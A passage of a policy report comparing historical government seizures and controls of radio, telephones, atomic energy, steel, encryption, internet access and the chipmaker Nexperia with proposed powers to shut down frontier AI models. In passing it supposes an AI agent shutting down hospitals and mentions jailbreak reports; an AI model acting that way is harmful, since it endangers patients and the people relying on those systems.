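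A week before the declaration of war, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels drafted a letter to Wilson seeking powers over radio in both war and peace. The Navy also bought stations during the war, and by December 1918 its purchases were set to raise its total from 58 to 111, according to the New York Herald (1918). Ten days after the armistice, a House committee chairman introduced a bill to make the Navy's control permanent. The purchases angered Congress, which had not approved them. The committee shelved the bill, and Congress barred the Navy from buying more stations.

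On February 29, 1920, more than fifteen months after the fighting stopped, the Navy returned the commercial stations it had seized, according to *100 Years of Radio History*, an account by the radio club WCCARA. This ended the government's monopoly, but by then the Navy had helped to create a private one. Howeth explains that the Navy considered American Marconi too close to Britain, which already dominated the world's undersea cables. It therefore encouraged General Electric to form the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over American Marconi's assets. RCA's charter required American directors and limited foreigners to 20 percent of the stock.

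### Telephones and telegraphs, 1918 to 1919

Albert Burleson, Wilson's Postmaster General, had argued for public ownership of the telephone since 1913. In the summer of 1918 he told Congress that federal control would keep spies from using the wires and prevent a strike from paralyzing them. Telegraph workers were threatening to strike on July 8. Wilson assured legislators that he would use the power only if a strike occurred, and the House passed the resolution granting it 222 to 4. The union then called off the strike at the Labor Secretary's request.

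Wilson signed the resolution anyway on July 16. Six days later, with no strike under way, he issued a proclamation taking over the network from July 31. The resolution let him act "whenever he shall deem it necessary" for national security, so his assurance about strikes had no legal force. Members of Congress considering an AI shutdown bill should judge it by its text rather than by officials' promises about how they would use it.

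Daily work changed little, because the Post Office had almost nobody who could run a telephone network. Burleson told the companies' employees to carry on, and from January 1919 a board of industry executives managed the system. He also agreed to generous terms with AT&T, the dominant telephone company. The government would maintain the company's dividend of eight dollars a share and cover any losses.

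Customers paid more under government control. On August 28, Burleson authorized installation charges of $5 to $15, which AT&T had long wanted. He later cut the charge to $3.50 but raised long-distance rates by 20 percent. Janson and Yoo put the total, including increases in local rates, at about $50 million. The network still lost money, and the government paid the companies about $13 million to make up the shortfall. The congressman who had sponsored the takeover said that if government control meant higher rates, "I owe it to my people and to Congress to apologize."

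Private owners would probably have raised rates too, because AT&T's payroll had grown from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, and copper cost twice as much in 1917 as in 1914. But private owners would have had to persuade state regulators first, whereas federal control let Burleson overrule the regulators.

Burleson also believed that competition between telephone companies was wasteful. He approved 34 mergers between local rivals, even though the Justice Department had made AT&T promise in 1913 to stop buying its direct competitors. Janson and Yoo argue that this helped AT&T regain its monopoly. AT&T's market share had fallen to about half by 1907 but rose to 80 percent by 1934. The 34 mergers can explain only part of that rise, but they show that a temporary manager can have a lasting effect on an industry.

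Courts in ten states blocked some of the rate increases. The Supreme Court overturned these rulings on June 2, 1919, by eight votes to one. According to the official summary of *Dakota Cent. Tel. Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), Congress had the power to authorize the takeover, and judges could not ask whether conditions justified it or whether the president had proper motives. The companies and the states therefore could not argue in court that the emergency was not real.

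Congress ended the takeover. By mid-1919, customers disliked the rates, state regulators wanted their powers back, and unions had found the government a tougher employer than the companies. The expected cost of buying the network was another obstacle to keeping it. *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, a Wilson administration document, valued AT&T's Bell system alone at about $1.2 billion. Wilson signed the law returning the wires on July 11, and the companies got them back at midnight on July 31, a year after the takeover began.

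The original resolution contained a time limit, but the limit depended on ratification of a peace treaty. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and the United States did not complete a separate peace with Germany until November 1921. If Congress had waited for the time limit, Burleson and his successor could have kept the network for two more years. A shutdown order that lasts "until the danger has passed" would have the same weakness.

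### Atomic energy, 1946 to 1964

The federal government had built nearly all of the atomic industry during the war, so it did not need to seize the industry from private owners. In 1945, Congress had to decide who would control it in peacetime.

The War Department supported the May–Johnson bill, introduced that October, which would have allowed serving officers to run the program. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against the bill because they objected to military control and to the bill's harsh penalties for breaking secrecy. In December, Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a rival bill that gave control to civilians. *The New World* (1962), a history of the program by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, describes how McMahon's bill became stricter during the debate, especially after news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada.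 A section that McMahon had called "Dissemination of Information" was renamed "Control of Information".

President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. It created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. A military committee could advise the commission and appeal its decisions, but could not give it orders. A joint committee of Congress supervised the atomic energy program. The commission took over the program from the Army on January 1, 1947.

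The Act made the commission the owner of all fissile material in the country, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. It also gave the commission nearly all the plants that could produce such material, though private companies kept operating many of them under contract. The Act entitled private owners to compensation for anything they lost.

The secrecy rules went further than state ownership. Any information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power was "restricted data" unless the commission released it. A physicist working alone with no government money could therefore make a discovery that was automatically secret. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

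These rules didn't preserve the American monopoly. The Soviet Union, helped by wartime spies, tested a bomb in August 1949. Britain had worked with the United States on the bomb during the war, but the Act cut off most of that cooperation, and Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. Controlling the material worked better than controlling the knowledge, because somebody who learns how a bomb works still has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium.

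State ownership may also have delayed civilian nuclear power in the United States. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid in June 1954, and Britain opened a larger plant in 1956. The first full-scale American plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, followed in December 1957. But the United States had cheap coal and oil, and its engineers had given priority to submarines, so state ownership was probably only one cause.

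President Dwight Eisenhower signed a new Atomic Energy Act on August 30, 1954. It allowed companies to own and run reactors under a government license, but the government still owned the fuel. Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel in August 1964, eighteen years after the first Act. The secrecy rules are still in force.

The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote atomic energy and make it safe. Critics complained that it was too lenient with an industry it was trying to build, and in 1974 Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies. A government that owned an AI laboratory would have a similar conflict, because the officials deciding whether to stop a dangerous model might also be responsible for delivering it on time.

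### Steel, 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike over pay, and Truman feared that a strike would leave the armed forces short of weapons. The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 let him seek a court order delaying the strike for 80 days. But he had vetoed that law, unions hated it, and the steelworkers had already postponed their strike for more than 80 days. According to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Truman instead ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer on April 8 to take control of the mills, and the companies' own managers kept running them on the government's behalf.

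Truman did not cite any law that specifically allowed him to seize the steel mills. His lawyers relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief. The companies sued at once, and a district judge ruled for them on April 29. An appeals court let the government keep the mills while the case continued.

The U.S. Supreme Court heard the case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), on May 12 and 13. On June 2, it ruled six to three that the seizure was unlawful. The companies got their mills back that day, 55 days after the seizure, and the workers then went on strike for 53 days. The seizure was too short, and changed too little in the mills, to have much effect on steelmaking.

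*Youngstown* is the best example of American courts stopping a president in an emergency, and they moved unusually fast. The first ruling still took 21 days, while Fable 5 was offline for 19. A company that lost its best model would need a judge to act much sooner.

### Jackson's three categories

Later courts have relied less on the majority opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson. As attorney general in 1941, he had defended President Franklin Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft plant. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, began from that experience. Undefined presidential powers, he wrote, hold "both practical advantages and grave dangers for the country". He then divided a president's actions into three categories:

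- Congress has given permission, openly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, and a court can object only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
- Congress has been silent. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result is likely to depend on events more than on abstract legal theory.
- Congress has refused, openly or by implication. The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb", and the president can use only powers that the Constitution puts beyond Congress's control.

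Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. Congress had established other procedures for such disputes, and in 1947 it had considered and rejected giving the president the power to seize plants. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, Justice Harold Burton also stressed that Congress had provided at least two procedures for such an emergency.

An order to shut down an AI model could fall into any of the three.

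| Situation | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Congress has passed H.R. 9917, and a covered incident has occurred | Permission | The law expressly allows the order |
| No AI statute exists, and the president orders a hosted model offline | Silence | Congress has neither granted nor refused the power |
| Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act, and the president uses another power against an imminent catastrophic risk | Refusal | The law would make its own procedure the only one |
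| Commerce sends another letter like the one in June | Disputed | Commerce would claim permission under export law, but critics say that law doesn't cover remote use of a model |

The hardest case, which the table leaves out, would arise if Congress passed H.R. 9917 and the president then ordered a model offline because of what it might do, before any incident. The company could argue that the order went against the wishes of Congress, which had considered when to allow a shutdown and had chosen to wait for an incident. The government could reply that the bill doesn't limit any other power. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court could accept either.

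Without a statute, a president who acted during a real attack would have some chance of winning in court. Louis Fisher points out in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that only two of the justices in the majority insisted on specific authority for a seizure. The others left the president more room to act in an emergency. If an AI agent were shutting down hospitals, a judge might hesitate to order the government to turn the agent back on. A president who acted on a disputed report about a jailbreak would have a much weaker case.

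*Youngstown* protects companies from a president who acts alone, but it gives them little protection from Congress. In *Dakota Central*, decided 33 years earlier, the statute left it entirely to the president to decide whether a takeover was necessary, and the government won easily. If Congress let a president stop any model they considered dangerous, judges might not examine whether the model was actually dangerous.

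The law has improved since 1919. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts can generally overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or ignores the evidence. The act covers decisions by the Secretary of Homeland Security but not by the president personally, which is a good reason to give a shutdown power to a department. Congress can also strengthen review by stating what officials have to prove.

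### The debate on nationalizing AI

People who expect the government to take over AI companies usually compare AI to the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that start-ups couldn't protect their model weights from Chinese spies and shouldn't be in charge of superintelligence. He expected the leading laboratories to join a national effort more or less voluntarily, rather than be seized as the steel mills were under Truman, and thought they might work with the government much as defense contractors work with the Pentagon.

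*Soft Nationalization* (2024), by Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted that officials would instead gain control gradually, through a mixture of narrower measures and without owning the companies. The events of 2026 fit this prediction better so far. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models to get its existing ones back, but the government bought no shares and appointed no managers. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, though, and an arrangement like this could develop into the project he described.

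Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a national race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. If the winner could dominate everyone else, rival states would have a strong reason to attack the project before it finished. The winner might also lose control of such powerful technology, or use it to escape democratic limits at home. These objections apply to private projects too, but rivals would find it harder to believe that a government project's aim was only commercial.

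Some writers want nationalization for reasons that have little to do with a race. Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill would have officials study nationalization as one option for dealing with superintelligence. Others want the government to own part of the companies. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for supporting such stakes after years of calling Democrats socialists.

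Adam Thierer opposes all of this in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political control, always on the grounds that something so powerful needs central management.

The telephone takeover supports Thierer's view. Officials exaggerated the emergency, and customers paid more. Janson and Yoo conclude that governments run communications networks best when the technology is fairly stable, the risks are well understood and the service needs little new investment. AI meets none of these conditions. Even in 1919, AT&T was installing 168,000 telephones in three months at about $150 each, a $25 million investment that its executives worried about financing.

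Atomic energy supports Ackerman's view better. Few people think that private companies should have been free to make and sell plutonium in 1946, and civilian control was an improvement on what the War Department had wanted. But plutonium had hardly any ordinary customers. A frontier model may help an attacker break into a hospital's computers and also schedule the hospital's operations. It has something in common with both plutonium and the telephone, so the rules that suited either one would suit it poorly.

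A partial stake could combine the disadvantages of both. The government would profit when a model sold well, so it would have a reason to leave the model running, but it would not necessarily learn more about the danger or gain any right to shut the model down.

### How far the cases apply to AI

Burleson and Truman took over the wires and the mills to keep them running, whereas an AI off switch is meant to shut a system down. Stopping a model takes less skill than operating one, so the Post Office's lack of engineers is a weak argument against a shutdown power. But running the network exposed Burleson to public pressure. The government set the rates, dealt with the strikes and covered the losses, and within a year most people wanted government control to end. Officials who turn off a model pay none of the company's bills, and if its users complained, officials could blame the company for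 making something dangerous. They would therefore face less pressure to end a shutdown, so a shutdown power needs a fixed end date more than a takeover does.

The wireless closures are better precedents because the Navy shut down some stations and ran others. Each station needed a tall antenna that neighbors could see, and its owner could physically shut down the station by taking the antenna down.

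Seizing an AI model or shutting it down is less effective because software can be copied. If the government had taken over Anthropic in June, it would have obtained Fable's weights, but it could not have been sure there were no other copies. It would also have gained no control over Kimi K2.7, which could find the same flaws. Advanced chips resemble fissile material more than models do, because they are scarce and hard to make. This is why the MIRI researchers want to count and inspect chips. Their proposed ban on research into more efficient training looks more like the secrecy rules of 1946, which held back American companies and allies but not the Soviet Union.

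Frontier AI companies also have customers all over the world. The telephone takeover mainly affected Americans, who could vote against the politicians responsible, and in November 1918 they elected a Republican Congress. Foreign users of an American model can't vote in American elections, but they can look for another supplier or build their own model, as Britain built its own bomb. A seizure would probably make them more likely to do so than a short shutdown would, because it would turn their supplier into a branch of a foreign government. The US Navy pushed British interests out of American radio because of a similar concern about foreign control.

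The Navy gave up radio and Burleson gave up the telephones because Congress made them, not because they thought the emergency was over. Congress could do this partly because owners, customers and state regulators were free to complain in public. If an AI shutdown were based on classified evidence, such complaints would be harder to judge, so Congress would need a way to see the evidence itself, as its joint committee did with atomic energy.

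| Case | Law and decision-maker | How long it lasted | What went back | Effect on the technology | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless | Radio Act of 1912; Wilson | April 1917 to February 1920 | The seized stations, to an industry that RCA soon dominated | Freed manufacturers from patent disputes; silenced amateurs | Officials may try to keep emergency powers, so the law should end them on a fixed date |
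| Telephones and telegraphs | Resolution of July 1918; Wilson | One year | The whole network, with higher rates | Encouraged mergers | Courts may not question the need for an order unless the law tells them to |
| Atomic energy | Atomic Energy Act of 1946; Congress | Fuel monopoly until 1964; secrecy rules continue | Little, since the government had built the industry | Kept private companies out of nuclear power until 1954 | Controlling scarce materials works better than controlling knowledge, and a regulator should not also be a promoter |
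| Steel | No specific statute; Truman | 55 days | All the mills | Almost none | A president who acts without Congress can lose in court, but probably too late to help with a short shutdown |

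## How governments controlled encryption, internet access and chip makers

A government can control a technology without taking over the companies that make it. The United States restricted encryption by requiring licenses to export it. Many governments order private phone companies to cut off internet access. In 2025 the Dutch government gave itself a veto over decisions at the chip maker Nexperia. The owners kept their property in all three cases, so these powers are closer to an AI off switch than Truman's seizure of the steel mills was.

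### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the State Department kept a list of munitions that nobody could export without a license, and strong encryption was on it along with tanks and missiles. The government cited national security. The National Security Agency intercepts foreign communications, and officials feared it would lose much of what it collected if people abroad could buy strong encryption.

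Americans could use encryption of any strength at home. From 1992, companies could fairly easily export software with keys of up to 40 bits. The browser maker Netscape therefore offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion, few enough for computers to try them all. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version in eight days, using about 120 computers.

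By then strong encryption had already spread abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. The export rules covered software on a disk but not in a printed book, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

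### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip called Clipper, which would give Americans strong encryption for their phone calls while leaving the government a way to listen. Each chip had its own secret key, which the government split into halves and stored at two agencies. At the start of a call, the phone sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's key. Police with legal authorization could record the call, collect both halves of the chip's key, use them to decrypt the call's key, and then decrypt the conversation.

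Using Clipper was voluntary, but officials hoped government purchases would make it the standard. Companies doubted that foreign customers would want a phone whose keys the US government held.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the access system. The receiving chip checked the extra block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could generate random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour on average. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the police couldn't use the block to decrypt it. Few people bought Clipper phones anyway, and the plan had failed within a few years.

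Blaze's result is relevant to proposals for AI chips that stop working without a valid license. A control built into a device has to withstand the device's owner, who can study it for as long as they like. Clipper's designers included some of the best cryptographers in the world, and they still left a way around its control. But a license control on a chip would be easier to check, because an inspector can see whether the chip has stopped running, while a phone call that bypassed Clipper's control could look normal.

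### The courts and the retreat

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a license, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger. However, a Washington court ruled against Philip Karn, an engineer who wanted to export on disk the same code that anyone could export in a book.

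No final court ruling struck down the controls, but the lawsuits added to pressure from software companies, which were losing foreign sales. In 1996, President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's civilian list. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. In January 2000, the Commerce Department let companies export consumer products with keys of any length to most customers after a single technical review, and let people post source code online if they notified the government.

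### Did controls on code hold?

The controls stopped working once people had published the code, because prosecutors who could frighten Zimmermann still had no way to retrieve a copy of PGP from someone in Norway.

Companies were easier to control. A company that wanted to sell one product worldwide had a good reason to leave strong encryption out of it, and most email and phone calls stayed unencrypted through the 1990s. Low demand was probably also a reason, since PGP was free but few people bothered to learn it.

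The weak versions also outlasted the rules that had made them necessary. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys. Software makers had left the option in for fifteen years after they stopped needing it. A shutdown mechanism that Congress required and later abandoned could also remain in AI systems, where attackers could exploit it after others had forgotten it.

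Open-weight models are much like PGP because users have their own copies, which users of hosted models never do. The failure of the encryption controls is therefore a strong argument against trying to recall published weights, but only a weak one against restricting a hosted model.

Frontier AI also costs more to build than encryption software. One programmer could write PGP, but training a frontier model takes a large data center, so fewer people can replace a model that a government restricts. But a Chinese model matched Fable on Amazon's tests, which suggests that AI already has some equivalent of those 805 foreign products.

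The free-speech argument is also less certain for AI. Judges protected source code partly because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read model weights that way, so Bernstein's argument would apply better to a paper on training methods than to the weights.

### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 already gives the American president power over communications networks, and that power could extend to the internet. The section descends from the radio law that Wilson used in 1917. A president who proclaims a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency can close radio stations or have the government use them. Congress extended the power to wire networks in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor. For wire networks, the president must proclaim a war or a threat of war involving the United States,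 and the power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does. The government must compensate the owners of any stations or networks it uses.

Congress was thinking of telephones and telegraphs, but internet traffic also travels along wires, and no court has decided whether the section covers it. A president might argue that a data center's network connection is a "facility or station for wire communication" and order it closed. That would cut off a hosted model's users without any AI statute. But such an order would probably require a threat of war, and a misbehaving coding agent would not meet that condition. The lower threshold applies to wireless connections, but few data centers depend on them.

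### The 2010 "kill switch" bill

In June 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. Under the bill, the president could declare an emergency if a cyberattack threatened critical infrastructure such as the power grid. The Department of Homeland Security could then order the infrastructure's owners to take protective measures.

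Opponents called this an "internet kill switch". Lieberman reinforced that criticism when he told CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed the same ability. The sponsors replied that section 706 was already broader and their bill more precise. That was a fair point about the text, but the bill left section 706 in place, just as H.R. 9917 leaves export control in place.

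The bill's limits compare well with those in H.R. 9917. The 2010 bill required officials to choose the least disruptive measures feasible. It limited emergencies to 30 days at a time, and under the version that a Senate committee approved, they could not exceed 120 days without Congress's approval. H.R. 9917 has no time limit. Even with these limits, the 2010 bill never reached a vote in the full Senate. The sponsors tried again in February 2011 with a new title, a right to go to court and a sentence denying any official the authority to shut down the internet. That version also failed.

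### Egypt, January 2011

The sponsors added that sentence because most of Egypt had just lost internet access. Protests against President Hosni Mubarak began on January 25, 2011. Shortly after midnight on January 28, most of the country's internet providers withdrew their routes, the announcements that tell other networks where to send traffic. Around nine-tenths of Egypt's networks became unreachable within minutes. Mobile phone calls stopped that day too. One provider, Noor, stayed up until January 31, and internet service returned on February 2.

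The government used a 2003 telecommunications law that let the authorities take control of networks for national security. Vodafone, which ran one of the mobile networks, said the law obliged it to comply. The authorities also made Vodafone send pro-government text messages. Emergency powers over a company can therefore be used for more than shutdowns. A government with similar power over an AI developer might care more about influencing the model's answers to the public than about whether the model runs.

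The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated the direct cost of the blackout at $90 million or more. The protests grew during the blackout, perhaps partly because people went outside to find out what was happening. Mubarak resigned on February 11.

Egypt's blackout was quick because a handful of companies carried nearly all the traffic. The United States has thousands of internet providers, and no official could reach them all in one night. Frontier AI is more like Egypt's internet in this respect, since an official would need only a few phone calls to reach the companies that run most of the leading hosted models.

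### How often governments cut off the internet

The digital rights group Access Now and a coalition of other organizations count internet shutdowns every year, using a broad definition that includes blocks on single platforms. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 shutdowns in 2024 and 289 in 2023. In 2016, Access Now found shutdowns in 28 countries, according to The Wire.

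Myanmar had 95 shutdowns and India 65, together just over half the total. Pakistan followed with 20, Russia with 19 and Iran with 11. The table lists the circumstances Access Now links to the shutdowns. Some shutdowns count under more than one heading, such as those during protests over an election result.

| Circumstance | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 | Myanmar's army cut phone and internet service in Tamu township while it was bombing nearby towns |
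| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 | Togo slowed the internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day for about two months |
| Elections | 12 | 8 | Tanzania blacked out the whole country for five days |
| School exams | 11 | 6 | Iraq cut access nationwide 36 times between May and September |

In Tamu, an aid worker said people had learned to run for underground shelters when their phones lost signal, because an air strike usually followed.

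Officials give much milder reasons for shutdowns. Authorities publicly admitted to a shutdown in only a third of the protest cases, and in those they cited national security or public safety. Most of the protests were against the government or led by the opposition. Officials say that shutdowns during exams are meant to prevent cheating. Rosson and Anthonio also found that 70 shutdowns coincided with killings, torture or other grave abuses, and that 75 shutdowns were still going on at the start of 2026.

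These counts depend heavily on the definition. Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* tracker recorded only 96 shutdowns in 14 countries between January 2025 and early 2026. Access Now's 313 include shutdowns that armed groups or foreign armies caused, as well as those ordered by a country's own government. Some of the increase since 2016 may come from better monitoring.

Most countries recorded no internet shutdown in 2025, and no American president has used section 706 to order one, so the figures don't show that every government with such a power will abuse it. The United States did appear on Access Now's list for the first time, with one case. The figures are better evidence about governments that face unrest and few checks. When those governments can cut off the internet with a phone call, they do it repeatedly, including for reasons as minor as a school exam.

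India is the most instructive case for legislators because it has written rules. Officials must publish their orders, each order can last no more than 15 days, and a committee reviews it. India still had the second-highest total of internet shutdowns. The committee is made up of government officials, so nobody outside the executive has to agree to an order. Time limits evidently do little when the officials who wanted an order can issue a new one after it expires.

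Courts have sometimes ruled against internet shutdowns, though slowly. In 2025 the court of the West African bloc ECOWAS ruled that Senegal had acted unlawfully in an earlier shutdown. Groups in Kenya are challenging four shutdowns in the country's High Court. In 2016 the UN Human Rights Council condemned deliberate disruption of internet access that violates human rights law, according to the Internet Society (2026). The number of countries with shutdowns has nearly doubled since then.

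Losing one AI model does less harm than losing the internet, because people can switch to another model and can still call an ambulance. A government can also order local carriers to cut off its population's internet access, whereas most governments can only block a foreign model, not stop it. But a president who wanted to keep protesters from organizing, or journalists from searching leaked documents, would have the same motive to stop a model as to slow the internet. In a close parallel to the exam cases, several Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, turned off photo recognition in their chatbots during the national university entrance exam in June 2025 so that students could not submit photos of the questions.

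### Nexperia and the Goods Availability Act

Nexperia makes simple chips, such as switches, and a car may contain hundreds of them. It is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, but belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes silicon wafers into chips in Britain and Germany, then sends many of them to a plant in Guangdong for assembly and testing. That plant has about 70 percent of the company's capacity for finished products, according to AM 920 The Answer's *A crisis at chipmaker Nexperia sent automakers scrambling. Here's what to know*.

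On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. For one year, the chip maker Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Karremans could block or reverse company decisions that might harm the company's future in Europe or the supply of its products (Dutch government, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Production was supposed to continue as normal. The government did not announce these measures until October 12.

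The stated reason for the order was that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had been improperly moving money, technology and production capacity to a foreign company. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs later said that without the order, Nexperia's wafer production would soon have left Europe.

American pressure mattered too. The United States had put Wingtech under export controls in late 2024 and extended them to its subsidiaries in September 2025. Van Gerven (2025) notes in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* that Karremans acted one day after it became clear that the controls would cover Nexperia.

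In a separate case, the Enterprise Chamber, a business court in Amsterdam, then granted a request from company insiders to suspend Zhang and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under a temporary administrator. Some press reports said the ministry had asked for these measures, but the Dutch government denies this.

Taylor Wessing points out that the 1952 Act has hardly any criteria for when a minister may use it and doesn't explain the power to reverse company decisions. This old, loosely worded emergency law was convenient for Karremans in the same way that export law was for Lutnick in June 2026.

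### China's answer and the car makers

China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant on October 4, according to Global Trade Alert's *China*. The Dutch government had wanted to ensure that Europe would have chips in an emergency, but its actions helped cause a chip supply emergency within days.

Honda stopped production at a Mexican factory that can build 200,000 cars a year. It put the cost of the shortage at 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion, according to Jiji Press' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025). Nissan set aside 25 billion yen for supply risks, partly because of Nexperia. BMW, Volkswagen and others used up reserve stocks. The chips are cheap, but car makers could not quickly find other suppliers that made enough of them.

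China began to ease the ban after Trump and Xi reached a trade truce. China said on November 9 that it had exempted chips for civilian use, according to Reuters' *China grants exemptions to export curbs on Nexperia chips for civilian use* (2025). Karremans suspended the order on November 19, after 50 days, and called this "a constructive step" in the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

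### What has happened since

The company stayed split after the order was suspended. In late October the Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to the Guangdong plant, saying that the Chinese unit refused to pay and ignored instructions. Ren (2026) reports in *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* that the Chinese unit set up its own management systems, signed contracts with Chinese wafer suppliers and moved to larger, more modern wafers. By August 2026 its chief executive claimed that almost all of its production was local and that it had delivered more than 40 billion chips in eleven months. These are the company's own figures, published by Chinese state media, but the unit has clearly survived without the Dutch headquarters.

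In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation and kept Zhang suspended. It said careless handling of a conflict of interest was one reason to doubt how he had run the company. It did not rule on whether Karremans had been right to intervene, and stressed that Wingtech still owns the shares (the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). An adviser to the Dutch Supreme Court has since recommended letting five of the chamber's rulings stand, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Advocaat-generaal*.

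Chinese courts have sided with Wingtech. One froze up to 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets, as AsiaOne's *Chinese court freezes $381m of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026) reported in September. On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to drop two claims in China and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, or face fines of up to 300 million euros. The officials the chamber appointed may now look for new investors. Wingtech calls their plans "expropriation" and says the ruling has no force in China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

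Nexperia recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, mostly because it had lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). These losses were more than half of its annual revenue.

It's hard to say how much of this the order caused. The American rule, the minister's order and the court's suspension of Zhang all came within about ten days, and China might have retaliated over the suspension alone. If the ministry is right that production was about to leave Europe, doing nothing would also have done harm. But the order was poorly suited to its purpose, because Karremans had authority over the headquarters but not over the plant that finished most of the chips. The court's measures have lasted longer and have a clearer basis, since judges heard the evidence and the owner could appeal.

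A European government that tried to control an American AI company would be in a similar position. It could give orders to the company's office in Paris or Dublin, but the weights and most of the servers would stay in the United States. Even the United States depends on other countries for AI hardware. A country that lost access to an important model might retaliate by restricting something else, as China did with car chips.

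The comparison is a poor guide to speed. Nexperia's Chinese unit needed most of a year and new suppliers to replace what it had lost, while an AI company's foreign branch could run the model again the same day if it already had the weights and enough chips. The aims also differ. Karremans wanted to keep products available, so China could defeat the order by withholding them. An official who wants to shut down a dangerous model needs nothing from the country that objects, provided the model runs only on machines in the official's own country.
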